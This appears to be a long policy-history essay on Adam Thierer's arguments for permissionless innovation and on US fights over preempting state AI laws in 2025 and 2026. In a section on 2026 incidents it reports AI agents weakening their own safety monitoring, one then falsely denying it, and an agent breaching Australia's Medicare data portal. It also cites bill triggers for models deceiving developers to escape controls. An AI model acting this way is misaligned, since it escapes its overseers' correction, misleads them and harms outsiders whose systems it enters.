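On 21 May 2025, in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer warned a House subcommittee that European and Californian rules were squeezing American developers. The next day the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's budget bill, which included a moratorium on state and local AI laws. Frazier and Thierer (2025) answered questions about the moratorium in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, written for R Street. The provision would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The main exceptions were for laws that treated AI like any other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy.

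The House provision went well beyond what Thierer had described in April. He had proposed pausing new rules at every level of government. The provision left federal agencies free to regulate, but it also stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed. Thierer had not said how long the pause should last, but ten years is a long time in this field, since OpenAI did not exist ten years before the House voted.

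Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, senators can remove any provision of such a bill whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A ban on state laws looked vulnerable, so the Senate Commerce Committee tied it to federal broadband grants, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Under this version, a state could keep its AI laws but would lose the grant money.

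Many opponents of the moratorium were Republicans. In May, forty attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia, asked Congress to drop it. In late June, seventeen Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas made the same request. They objected that Congress would take away the states' power to protect their residents and offer nothing in its place. That objection does not depend on any view about extinction or even about frontier models. Tennessee, for example, had passed a law to stop people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

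Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. Their deal shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's voice, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Thierer welcomed the deal on 30 June, but Blackburn abandoned it the same day because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had lost.

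### From a moratorium to selective preemption

In his September 2025 testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer still considered another moratorium possible but focused mostly on a narrower plan. Congress would expressly preempt state rules on frontier models and leave the safety of those models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI systems. Congress would also stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias. States could still punish harmful uses of AI under general law and make their own rules for AI in policing, schools and elections.

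He accepted that new federal rules might be necessary, including transparency requirements or "tailored liability rules". His position was therefore more moderate than his rhetoric about Europe suggests. A federal disclosure law for frontier developers would fit it, so on frontier models he disagreed with California mainly about who should regulate.

He prefers federal to state regulation on the grounds that frontier models affect the whole country and that state officials lack technical expertise and classified intelligence. The first is a common argument for federal law. The second raises a problem that libertarians had pointed out before, because the public cannot check classified intelligence. Brito and Watkins objected to the campaign for cybersecurity rules partly for that reason. If federal officials regulate AI based on secret evidence, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether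 those officials have inflated a threat or ignored one.

Thierer also suggested that courts might find some state AI laws unconstitutional even if Congress did nothing. Judges sometimes strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. But such challenges are hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

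### Counting a thousand bills

The count of 1,000 AI bills did more than any other figure to make preemption seem urgent. In his April comments, Thierer wrote that legislators had introduced more than 900 AI-related bills by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. In May he and Kevin Frazier published an article titled *1,000 AI Bills*, and in September Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 were "already pending". Most legislatures had finished their sessions by September, so many of those bills had passed or died.

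The count covers bills that concern AI in some way, whether or not they regulate AI companies. It includes bills on deepfakes, schools and the government's own use of AI, and some that would only set up a committee to study the subject. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the claim in 2025 and estimated that about 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI, and that up to nine in ten of the rest imposed no specific new requirements on developers.

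Other counts point the same way:

| What the figure covers | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI-related bills that legislators had introduced by spring | About 1,000 |
| AI measures that states adopted, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures | About 100, in 38 states |
| Bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum | 210, in 42 states |
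| Those of the 210 that legislatures passed | 20 |
| Most significant frontier model bills, according to the Carnegie Endowment | 3 |

These organisations used different definitions, so the rows are not subsets of one list. The Carnegie Endowment's three bills were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill. Thierer's comments mention similar measures in Illinois and Massachusetts. Even a generous count of frontier bills would be around one percent of the headline figure.

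Thierer could reply that a few laws are enough to do damage. He told Congress that some states have far more influence than others, and that companies would have to comply with "the most aggressive regulatory baseline". But this is a different complaint from the patchwork one. A developer that follows California's rules everywhere faces one strict standard, not fifty conflicting ones, and the number of bills in other states hardly matters.

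The patchwork complaint is stronger where no single standard would satisfy every state. Thierer notes that state bills define "high risk" and even "artificial intelligence" differently, so a company might have to classify the same product several times. This burdens businesses that use AI in hiring or lending more than it burdens frontier developers, because the state laws that cover frontier developers are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

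### What would a patchwork cost?

Thierer's testimony cites two essays by the economist Will Rinehart as evidence on cost. One is about a California bill on automated decisions. For the other, Rinehart had language models read several AI measures and estimate the hours of work that compliance would take. This is an easy way to get a rough figure, and official estimates of compliance costs are often poor. But the estimates are forecasts for particular measures, and nobody has compared them with what companies spent. They also do not measure the extra cost of differences between states, which is what makes a patchwork worse than a single federal law with the same requirements.

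The best-known estimate of that extra cost concerns privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation calculated that fifty different state privacy laws would cost businesses outside each state $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over a decade. It extrapolated from estimates of the cost of California's law and assumed that every state would pass a privacy law. About twenty had done so by the end of 2025. The figure also cannot be applied to AI safety laws, because privacy laws cover many ordinary businesses, whereas the main duties in the frontier laws fall on a handful of very large developers.

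A patchwork of state AI laws must cost something, since lawyers have to read each law. But nobody has shown that it costs frontier developers more than a trivial share of their budgets.

### The race with China

Preemption's supporters also argue that state laws could hand victory to China. In April 2025 Thierer wrote that China was "rapidly catching up to America" and that a wave of laws like SB 1047 would be "devastating" to American AI. In September he said that allowing a patchwork would be like the country "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of an "AI Cold War". In Walton's form, the argument runs:

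- **Fearful situation:** China overtakes the United States in AI, with grave results for American security.
- **Conditional premise:** if states regulate AI developers, this will happen.
- **Conclusion:** Congress should stop the states from regulating them.

Chinese competition in AI is real. In testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute cited a *New York Times* report that Chinese models were closing the gap with those of Anthropic and OpenAI (Chilson 2026). By the end of the year, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, and Chinese companies made the most capable open models.

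The main handicap for Chinese developers is a shortage of advanced chips. Their chip supply depends on Chinese manufacturing, smuggling and federal export controls, and a state safety law affects none of these.

The conditional premise is much weaker than the first. Supporting it would require evidence that state rules slow American developers enough to matter in a contest measured in months. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 without any visible slowdown, though small delays would be hard to detect. Chinese developers also face regulation. Since 2023, the Chinese government has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public.

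Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation, which Thierer quoted in 2013, covers only elites. This argument's proponents qualify, since they include a president, committee chairmen and policy analysts. Disinterested experts would accept their fear of Chinese competition as reasonable, but no disinterested analysis supports the claim that state disclosure laws would decide the outcome of that competition. The proponents may not have exaggerated deliberately, because most of them probably believe the claim. Thierer's own definition is looser and requires only frightening rhetoric that exaggerates a harm. The word "devastating" meets it, at least for the laws that states went on to pass.

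Supporters of the moratorium reply that a lead of a few months is easy to lose and might be impossible to regain, so Congress should not wait for proof that state laws have ended it. They add that the harm would build up gradually across many states, and no single law would ever look decisive. This is sensible reasoning about an uncertain but possibly irreversible loss, and it has the same structure as the case for precaution against AI itself. A libertarian can distinguish the two because a moratorium restrains governments and leaves private people free. That is a moral reason to put the burden of proof on regulators, but the predicted defeat remains just as hypothetical.

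### The executive order

Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new language, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said it could be added to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so a provision in it does not need to pass on its own. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties objected, as did Sanders and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis. The leaders left the provision out of the bill.

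On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order told federal agencies to use powers they already had. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the libertarian group TechFreedom, reviewed the results six months later. According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, only the Justice Department had met its deadline:

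| Agency | Task | Position on 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sue states whose AI laws are unconstitutional or conflict with federal rules | Set up a task force in January and joined xAI's suit against Colorado |
| Commerce Department | List "onerous" state laws and deny those states some broadband money | Had published neither the list nor the funding policy |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones | Was waiting for the Commerce Department |
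| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws | Was more than two months late |

Jung counts the Colorado case as the task force's first win, although no court ruled on the government's argument. He also points out that lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and that the department had relied on a private company to bring this suit. He concludes that only Congress can preempt state law broadly and that it will need votes from both parties.

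The Abundance Institute kept pressing Congress to act. Chilson signed a letter supporting temporary preemption, organised by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity (2026). In March the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens". Critics called the framework empty. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026) compared it to the term sheet that opens a business negotiation.

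Libertarians did not like every preemption bill. Blackburn's draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would have overridden conflicting state laws but added many federal rules. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes Thierer's criticism of the draft. His opposition is some evidence that he cares about the amount of regulation as well as its source.

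### The federal government changes its mind

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a "remarkable shift" in the administration, which until then had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to preempt state laws. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, called for an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models, but the administration soon backed away from the idea.

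On 12 June, the government used powers meant for controlling exports to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models. Chilson and Thierer condemned the order in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. As the R Street Institute recounts, they wrote that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of this power would make companies delay new models and was horrible for the whole industry. They applied their principles consistently, criticizing a Republican administration and defending a company whose views on regulation they reject. But the episode weakens the case for putting frontier models solely under federal control. Nine months earlier, Thierer had counted federal officials' access to classified intelligence as a reason to trust them over the states, and those officials had now acted on national security grounds without explaining their decision.

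In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act in early June. It would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years but let states regulate how people use AI. Thierer had recommended the same division in September. In exchange, the draft would have required large developers to write and follow safety plans and report serious incidents to CAISI, according to Axios.

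DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The federal duties that would replace them were similar but not identical. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that companies would have had to report some incidents before anyone was hurt, but not cases where a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring.

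Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because its preemption was too sweeping. A House Democratic commission on AI rejected it as a basis for talks. Anthropic wanted courts to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safety rules, objected that preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while the private auditors meant to oversee developers would take years to establish. During that gap, neither the federal government nor the states would have had much oversight.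 In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that combined preemption with a duty of care and a power to stop releases. Its sponsors were still far from a deal in October.

By then even some Republicans who supported preemption wanted stronger federal powers. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had warned in 2025 against regulating so much that "we destroy the AI industry", a line Thierer quoted with approval. In October 2026 Guthrie said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

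### Three bills that would leave stronger state laws in place

Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and three frontier AI proposals were under discussion by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation system for advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would demand:

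| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before any release | Binding federal standards and a power to block release |

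None of the three would override stronger state laws. Each would set what lawyers call a floor, meaning that every developer must meet the federal requirements and states may add to them. The House's 2025 moratorium would have restricted state laws without setting any federal requirements. The changes to Trahan's bill show how far the politics had moved. Obernolte co-sponsored the July version, which would have displaced some state laws, but he had not signed on to the revision.

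Maloy, who represents Utah, is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three. She says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her argument resembles the Republican governors' objection to the moratorium.

The choice between a floor and a ceiling affects what California can do. In November a report that Newsom had commissioned called for the state to have the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more powerful successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations starting in January. California could still adopt them under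 any of the three federal bills.

Earlier statements by R Street and Abundance conflict with all three proposals, though not equally. In his testimony, Thierer asked Congress to expressly preempt state rules on frontier models, which none of the three would do. The MONITOR Act is a licensing system, and Chilson and Thierer had opposed licensing when Hassett suggested it. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Thierer had wanted CAISI to oversee frontier model safety, but he had also asked for "light-touch" federal rules, and such a limit is hard to describe that way. The revised FRONTIER Act is closest to what he told Congress he could accept, since it sets no binding safety standards, but it would still let officials block a model before it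 had hurt anyone.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors released a draft on 2 December. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect only after 18 months. The White House was moving faster. Its Super Intelligence Force, unveiled in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

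## 2026: when does a harm stop being hypothetical?

Each of the three bills before Congress would let officials block a model before it had hurt anyone. Permissionless innovation normally rules that out, but Thierer and the writers he draws on all allow exceptions for the worst dangers. Whether advanced AI qualifies depends on how they worded those exceptions and what evidence they would accept.

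### The wording of the exceptions

In his 2013 article, Thierer wrote that prohibition is "potentially the right answer" for some technologies, such as uranium, because misuse could be catastrophic. He also wrote that anticipatory regulation or even prohibition might be advisable "in certain limited circumstances", but only if there was evidence of clear harm or market failure.

The exception in *Permissionless Innovation* is broader. Thierer generally asked for evidence of actual harm, but noted that American law has set this rule aside where a potential harm is "extreme in character and poses a direct threat to physical well-being". He called such cases extremely rare and said they mostly involve health and safety measures meant to avoid catastrophe. In his 2023 paper on existential risk, he also counted irreversibility as a reason for precaution.

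A hypothetical harm does not count under the general rule, but it can count under the exception, which covers "potential" harms, if it is grave enough. For example, governments banned private uranium without waiting for a private owner to build a bomb, because they knew from physics and from Hiroshima what the material could do. Evidence of what a technology can do should then be enough to restrict anything equally dangerous, but Thierer does not say how strong that evidence must be.

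In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky calls resilience inferior only under "rather strict conditions", which depend more on knowledge than on the severity of the danger. People must know what the danger is, when it will come, how to prevent it and how much prevention to apply, and must then act on that knowledge. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's 1988 book, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky favoured resilience even for a predictable danger if nobody knew what to do about it, because clumsy prevention may do more harm than good.

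Elsewhere Wildavsky gave severity more weight. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society so precarious that the slightest error could cause a catastrophe. They wrote that such a society would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". But they added that a society can imagine potentially limitless nightmares and could use up its resources guarding against evils that never come.

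In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) suggested a compromise in which society would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they occur. He wrote that he was not advocating nuclear power and objected only to a rule that would forbid any new technology without a guarantee against errors. He would even want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country that relies on a single source has nothing to fall back on. Businesses and governments that build on the same few frontier models could face a similar problem.

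### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Thierer's 2013 article quotes Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) to show that innovators could never meet the burden of proof that strong precaution places on them. But *The Paralyzing Principle* also calls it sensible to let governments regulate without decisive evidence of harm. Thierer's 2014 book also cites Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* in its case against planning for worst cases, though one chapter of *Laws of Fear* defends planning for some of them.

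*Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2005) proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for situations where people face catastrophic risks and cannot assign probabilities to them. In those situations, Sunstein argues, regulators might do best to follow what decision theorists call maximin, which means identifying the worst outcome of each policy and choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

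Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates maximin with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks wiser. If you knew that A had a one in ten million chance of getting you shot, and that B nearly always ended in the slap, you might prefer A.

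Gardiner argued that maximin makes sense under three conditions he took from the political philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up to avoid it. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

Sunstein thinks AI may meet the first condition, since he sees no basis for assigning a probability to horrific harm from AI within 50 years. But AI does not meet the condition that preventing the worst case means giving up little, because eliminating every worst case would also eliminate what he calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by preventing it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities.

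Sunstein also gives a warning that helps the sceptics. Earlier defenders of maximin used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as model cases, and he says these examples now "look badly out of date". The deaths that followed Japan's nuclear shutdown support him on nuclear power.

When a harm is irreversible but poorly understood, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying now to keep the "option" of preventing it later. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) adds that politicians may delay precautions without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits distant. Thierer's account of politics includes only the opposite mistake, in which politicians rush to act because the public is frightened.

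Sunstein's approach gives little support to a ban on advanced AI, because the burden would be so great, but much more to light measures that would let a government act quickly if the danger turned out to be real.

### The argument about trial and error

Wildavsky's case for resilience rests on learning from mistakes. The safety advocates' reply can be set out in three steps:

1. Trial and error makes a technology safe only if people can see its errors, the damage is limited and society can recover from it.
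2. Advanced AI may cause errors that are hidden, enormous or permanent.
3. Society should therefore not rely on trial and error alone to make advanced AI safe.

Few people dispute the first step. Wildavsky wrote that people should sample the unknown "in small doses". He also assumed that somebody would be looking for the errors, and Short objected to this. Many hazards came to light only through scientific study and careful monitoring, which governments did much to provide. Wildavsky expected companies to learn from their mistakes in ways that improved safety, but Short wrote that research had seldom supported the assumption that doing so suited their short-term interests.

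The two sides disagree about the second step. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, names Thierer as a leading advocate of leaving AI to the market and argues that people tend to notice exponential growth too late. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. The paper adds that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, and that markets handle the largest risks poorly because most of the harm falls on other people.

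Libertarian writers answer that the advocates assume this step without showing it. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) would keep permissionless innovation for "Boring AI", his term for nearly all applications, and reserve intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He was responding to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had himself complained that some of the loudest voices on AI risk demanded extreme measures without evidence to justify them.

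The second step claims only that AI *may* cause hidden or permanent errors. That is hard to deny, but it supports only the modest conclusion that society should do more than wait. A ban would need a stronger premise. Frazier's standard, by contrast, is too hard to meet in advance, because complete proof that an error is permanent comes only after the error has happened. Before then, people can gather partial evidence on each condition, and several events in 2026 provided some.

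### Incidents at OpenAI and the Medicare breach

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Fortune reported the total that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, and most of the cases dated from May or June. The cases show that agents misbehave in practice, but not how often, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and 19 could be many or few depending on how many tasks the agents performed.

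A few days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The cases bear on whether errors are visible, though they are not evidence of a hidden plan. A developer relies on monitoring to see what its agents do, and although OpenAI caught both cases, it cannot count any that it missed.

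The clearest case of harm to outsiders came from Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. Nobody told the government until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

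This was an actual harm, so a rule against such breaches would satisfy even Thierer's general test. It was also limited and recoverable, and it is not evidence that an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The delay matters more for the argument about trial and error, because a government cannot fix a weakness in its systems, or warn anyone else about it, until it knows something went wrong.

### A broken signature scheme and the PHP scare

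Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July, describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years when Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours, with about $100,000 in usage costs. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

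The discovery is an example of trial and error working well. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so finding the weakness hurt no one and kept a weak design from becoming a standard. It also shows that a model can find serious weaknesses that specialists have missed, an ability that would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender. It does not show that a criminal could have done the same work, or that cryptography already in use is equally weak.

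An estimated 70 percent of websites rely on the programming language PHP, and on 21 October its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, published in December, lists the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among the organisations that temporarily restricted access to their sites.

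By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation. The flaws were real, and the fixes and restrictions may be why mass attacks did not follow, though someone compiling a list of technopanics might still include the episode. It mostly supports resilience, since website owners coped with a serious danger within days. But it also shows a limit of resilience, because much of the web had the same two flaws, and Short noted that backups protect a system only if they do not fail for the same reason as the part they replace.

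None of these events was a catastrophe, and none is known to have done permanent damage. They provide no direct evidence for the most frightening part of the safety advocates' second step, but they do show that dangerous abilities already exist and that some failures stay hidden for months. Sexton (2026) makes the same distinction in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way. He writes that catastrophic effects are "still theoretical" but that the capabilities that could cause them are not, especially in cybersecurity. He concludes that the government should vet frontier models before release.

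### Disagreements among market-minded writers

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, accepts evidence of capability as grounds for some regulation. In *Be It Enacted*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he proposes a federal law with transparency requirements for frontier developers. He sees "sufficient real-world evidence" that frontier models can give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, although he concedes that nobody knows when or how far those risks will materialise. His bill also includes a learning period that would expire after three years, but the transparency rules would remain in force after that.

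Frazier's demand for proven risks sounds stricter, but he leaves room for disclosure too. He notes that AI companies have no clear business interest in revealing certain information about how they train their models, and that governing AI well probably depends on that information. He treats this as a market failure. Under Thierer's 2013 test, a market failure can substitute for evidence of harm, so a disclosure rule could pass before anyone was hurt. The rule would also have to come before the proof Frazier wants, since outsiders cannot prove a risk using information that only the companies hold.

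He is less satisfied with the states' rules. He complains that many lack expiry dates or any plan to measure whether they work. Start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds spare them the burden.

Thierer told Congress in 2025 that federal transparency requirements might be necessary, so his position on disclosure is close to Ball's. In 2026 Thierer most firmly opposed stronger controls. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked it in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), calling its provisions among the most radical in the history of American legislation. Sunstein's question about what people would lose gives them a good argument against such a ban, but a much weaker one against a duty to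 report incidents.

After the November elections, Londoño (2026) observed in a Cato Institute post, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. He saw a chance for light regulation that "addresses core concerns" without sacrificing innovation. This position is notable for a libertarian institute because it assumes that some of the concerns deserve a law.

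The language of panic was still in use in July 2026, when Mark Dalton applied it to fears of open models in the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. He nevertheless called it "understandable" that policymakers were nervous after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

Positions on liability are still changing. Ball writes that he has changed his mind about the common law, on which Thierer would rely. According to Short, Wildavsky counted injury law as resilience when courts made people pay only for harm that was their fault. He thought strict liability, under which they pay regardless of fault, turned it into a form of anticipation, because the fear of lawsuits keeps new products off the market. He would therefore have classed the SAFE AI Act's liability rule as anticipation if it did not require victims to prove carelessness.

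### Which measures count as resilience?

Thierer's four responses to risk give a rough way to sort the measures now under discussion:

| Measure | Thierer's category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and published safety frameworks | Resilience | He lists transparency under resilience |
| Audit of whether a developer kept its commitments | Mostly resilience | It produces information and does not stop a release |
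| Independent test with published results | Mostly resilience | The same |
| Test that a model must pass before release | Anticipatory regulation | It restricts the model before any harm |
| Government approval before release | Anticipatory regulation | He lists licensing here |
| Ban on superintelligence | Prohibition | It suppresses the technology itself |

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are therefore mostly resilience measures, though Thierer could object that they are compulsory. He wrote in 2013 that public policy may encourage resilience but that nobody can force it on people or institutions "from above". Read strictly, this would rule out every legal duty to report. But companies have little reason to publicise their own failures, and trial and error works poorly when the people at risk never hear about the errors. A libertarian who wants society to learn from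 experience has a reason to support compulsory reporting, whatever they think about catastrophe.

According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, the bill has four triggers for a "critical safety incident" that a company would have to report. Three require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls, and loss of control over a model. Reports of near misses would let regulators learn from a failure before it caused serious harm. California's narrower definition leaves some near misses out.

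Audits and tests are harder to classify. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework", and proposes independent bodies that would test models directly, much as crash tests check cars. CAISI and other federal agencies would help decide how much risk is acceptable. A published test result is information that customers and insurers can use as they like, but the test becomes anticipatory regulation if a developer must pass it before releasing a model.

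Requiring approval before release is clearly anticipation, and at present it does not meet Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of one proposed framework, points out that evaluations of severe risks depend on methods that do not yet exist. Officials who had to approve models without reliable tests might delay safe ones and pass dangerous ones. This is a stronger objection to licensing than the complaint that the danger is hypothetical. But without such tests, developers cannot show that their models' errors will stay small either.

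## 2009 to 2026: the ideas and the money behind the argument

Thierer opposed new rules for media and communications long before anyone proposed licences for AI models. He took many of his premises from earlier writers, and some of those premises hold only under conditions that the writers spelled out. His critics tend to pay more attention to his employers' donors, whose money helps determine which arguments legislators hear.

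### Where the premises come from

The premise that officials cannot foresee how a technology will develop draws most heavily on the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, who each know something about a particular time and place. No planner can collect it all, but prices convey the part that other people need. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, although few of them know why it is scarce. Thierer extends the point to inventions, arguing that nobody knows their best uses until many people have tried them.

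Hayek's argument is weaker where a product harms outsiders, because prices leave out damage that neither the buyer nor the seller pays for. He recognised this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he gave factory smoke as an example and accepted that a government could require special precautions with poisonous substances, as long as the benefits exceeded the costs. His argument also assumes that the relevant knowledge is dispersed. The company that trained a frontier model holds much of what a regulator would want to know about it, and the regulator could collect that information through a disclosure law.

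Thierer's confidence that people will adapt comes partly from Julian Simon, whom he quoted on special interests. In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), Simon argued that shortages raise prices, which gives people a reason to look for substitutes, and that their discoveries usually leave society better off than before. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper, after inflation, in ten years, and he won. Economists later reran the bet for other decades of the twentieth century and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not. The long rise in incomes and life expectancy is better evidence for Simon's view. But the process he described works only if people have a warning, such as a rising price, and time to respond, and an accident may give them neither.

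In *The Vision of the Anointed* (1995), Thomas Sowell, another economist, described how he thought intellectuals promote their causes. He wrote that they announce a great danger the public has not noticed, demand urgent government action, want the few who understand the danger to restrict everyone else, and dismiss anyone who disagrees as ignorant or badly motivated. Thierer's account of elitism as a cause of panic is very similar. Yet scientists who discover a real danger also notice it before the public does, and may want the government to act quickly. Of the behaviors Sowell described, only dismissing critics is wrong whether or not the danger is real, and people who call their opponents panicked can do it too.

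Thierer's choice between permissionless innovation and precaution resembles a division in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) by Virginia Postrel, a former editor of *Reason*. Postrel contrasted "dynamists", who welcome a future that nobody controls, with "stasists", who want either to preserve the present or to have experts manage change. Both divisions have the same weakness, since someone who wants crash tests for cars but no special rules for video games doesn't fit on either side. Postrel thought a dynamic society needed simple, lasting rules that protect criticism and feedback, and a duty to report accidents could be one of them.

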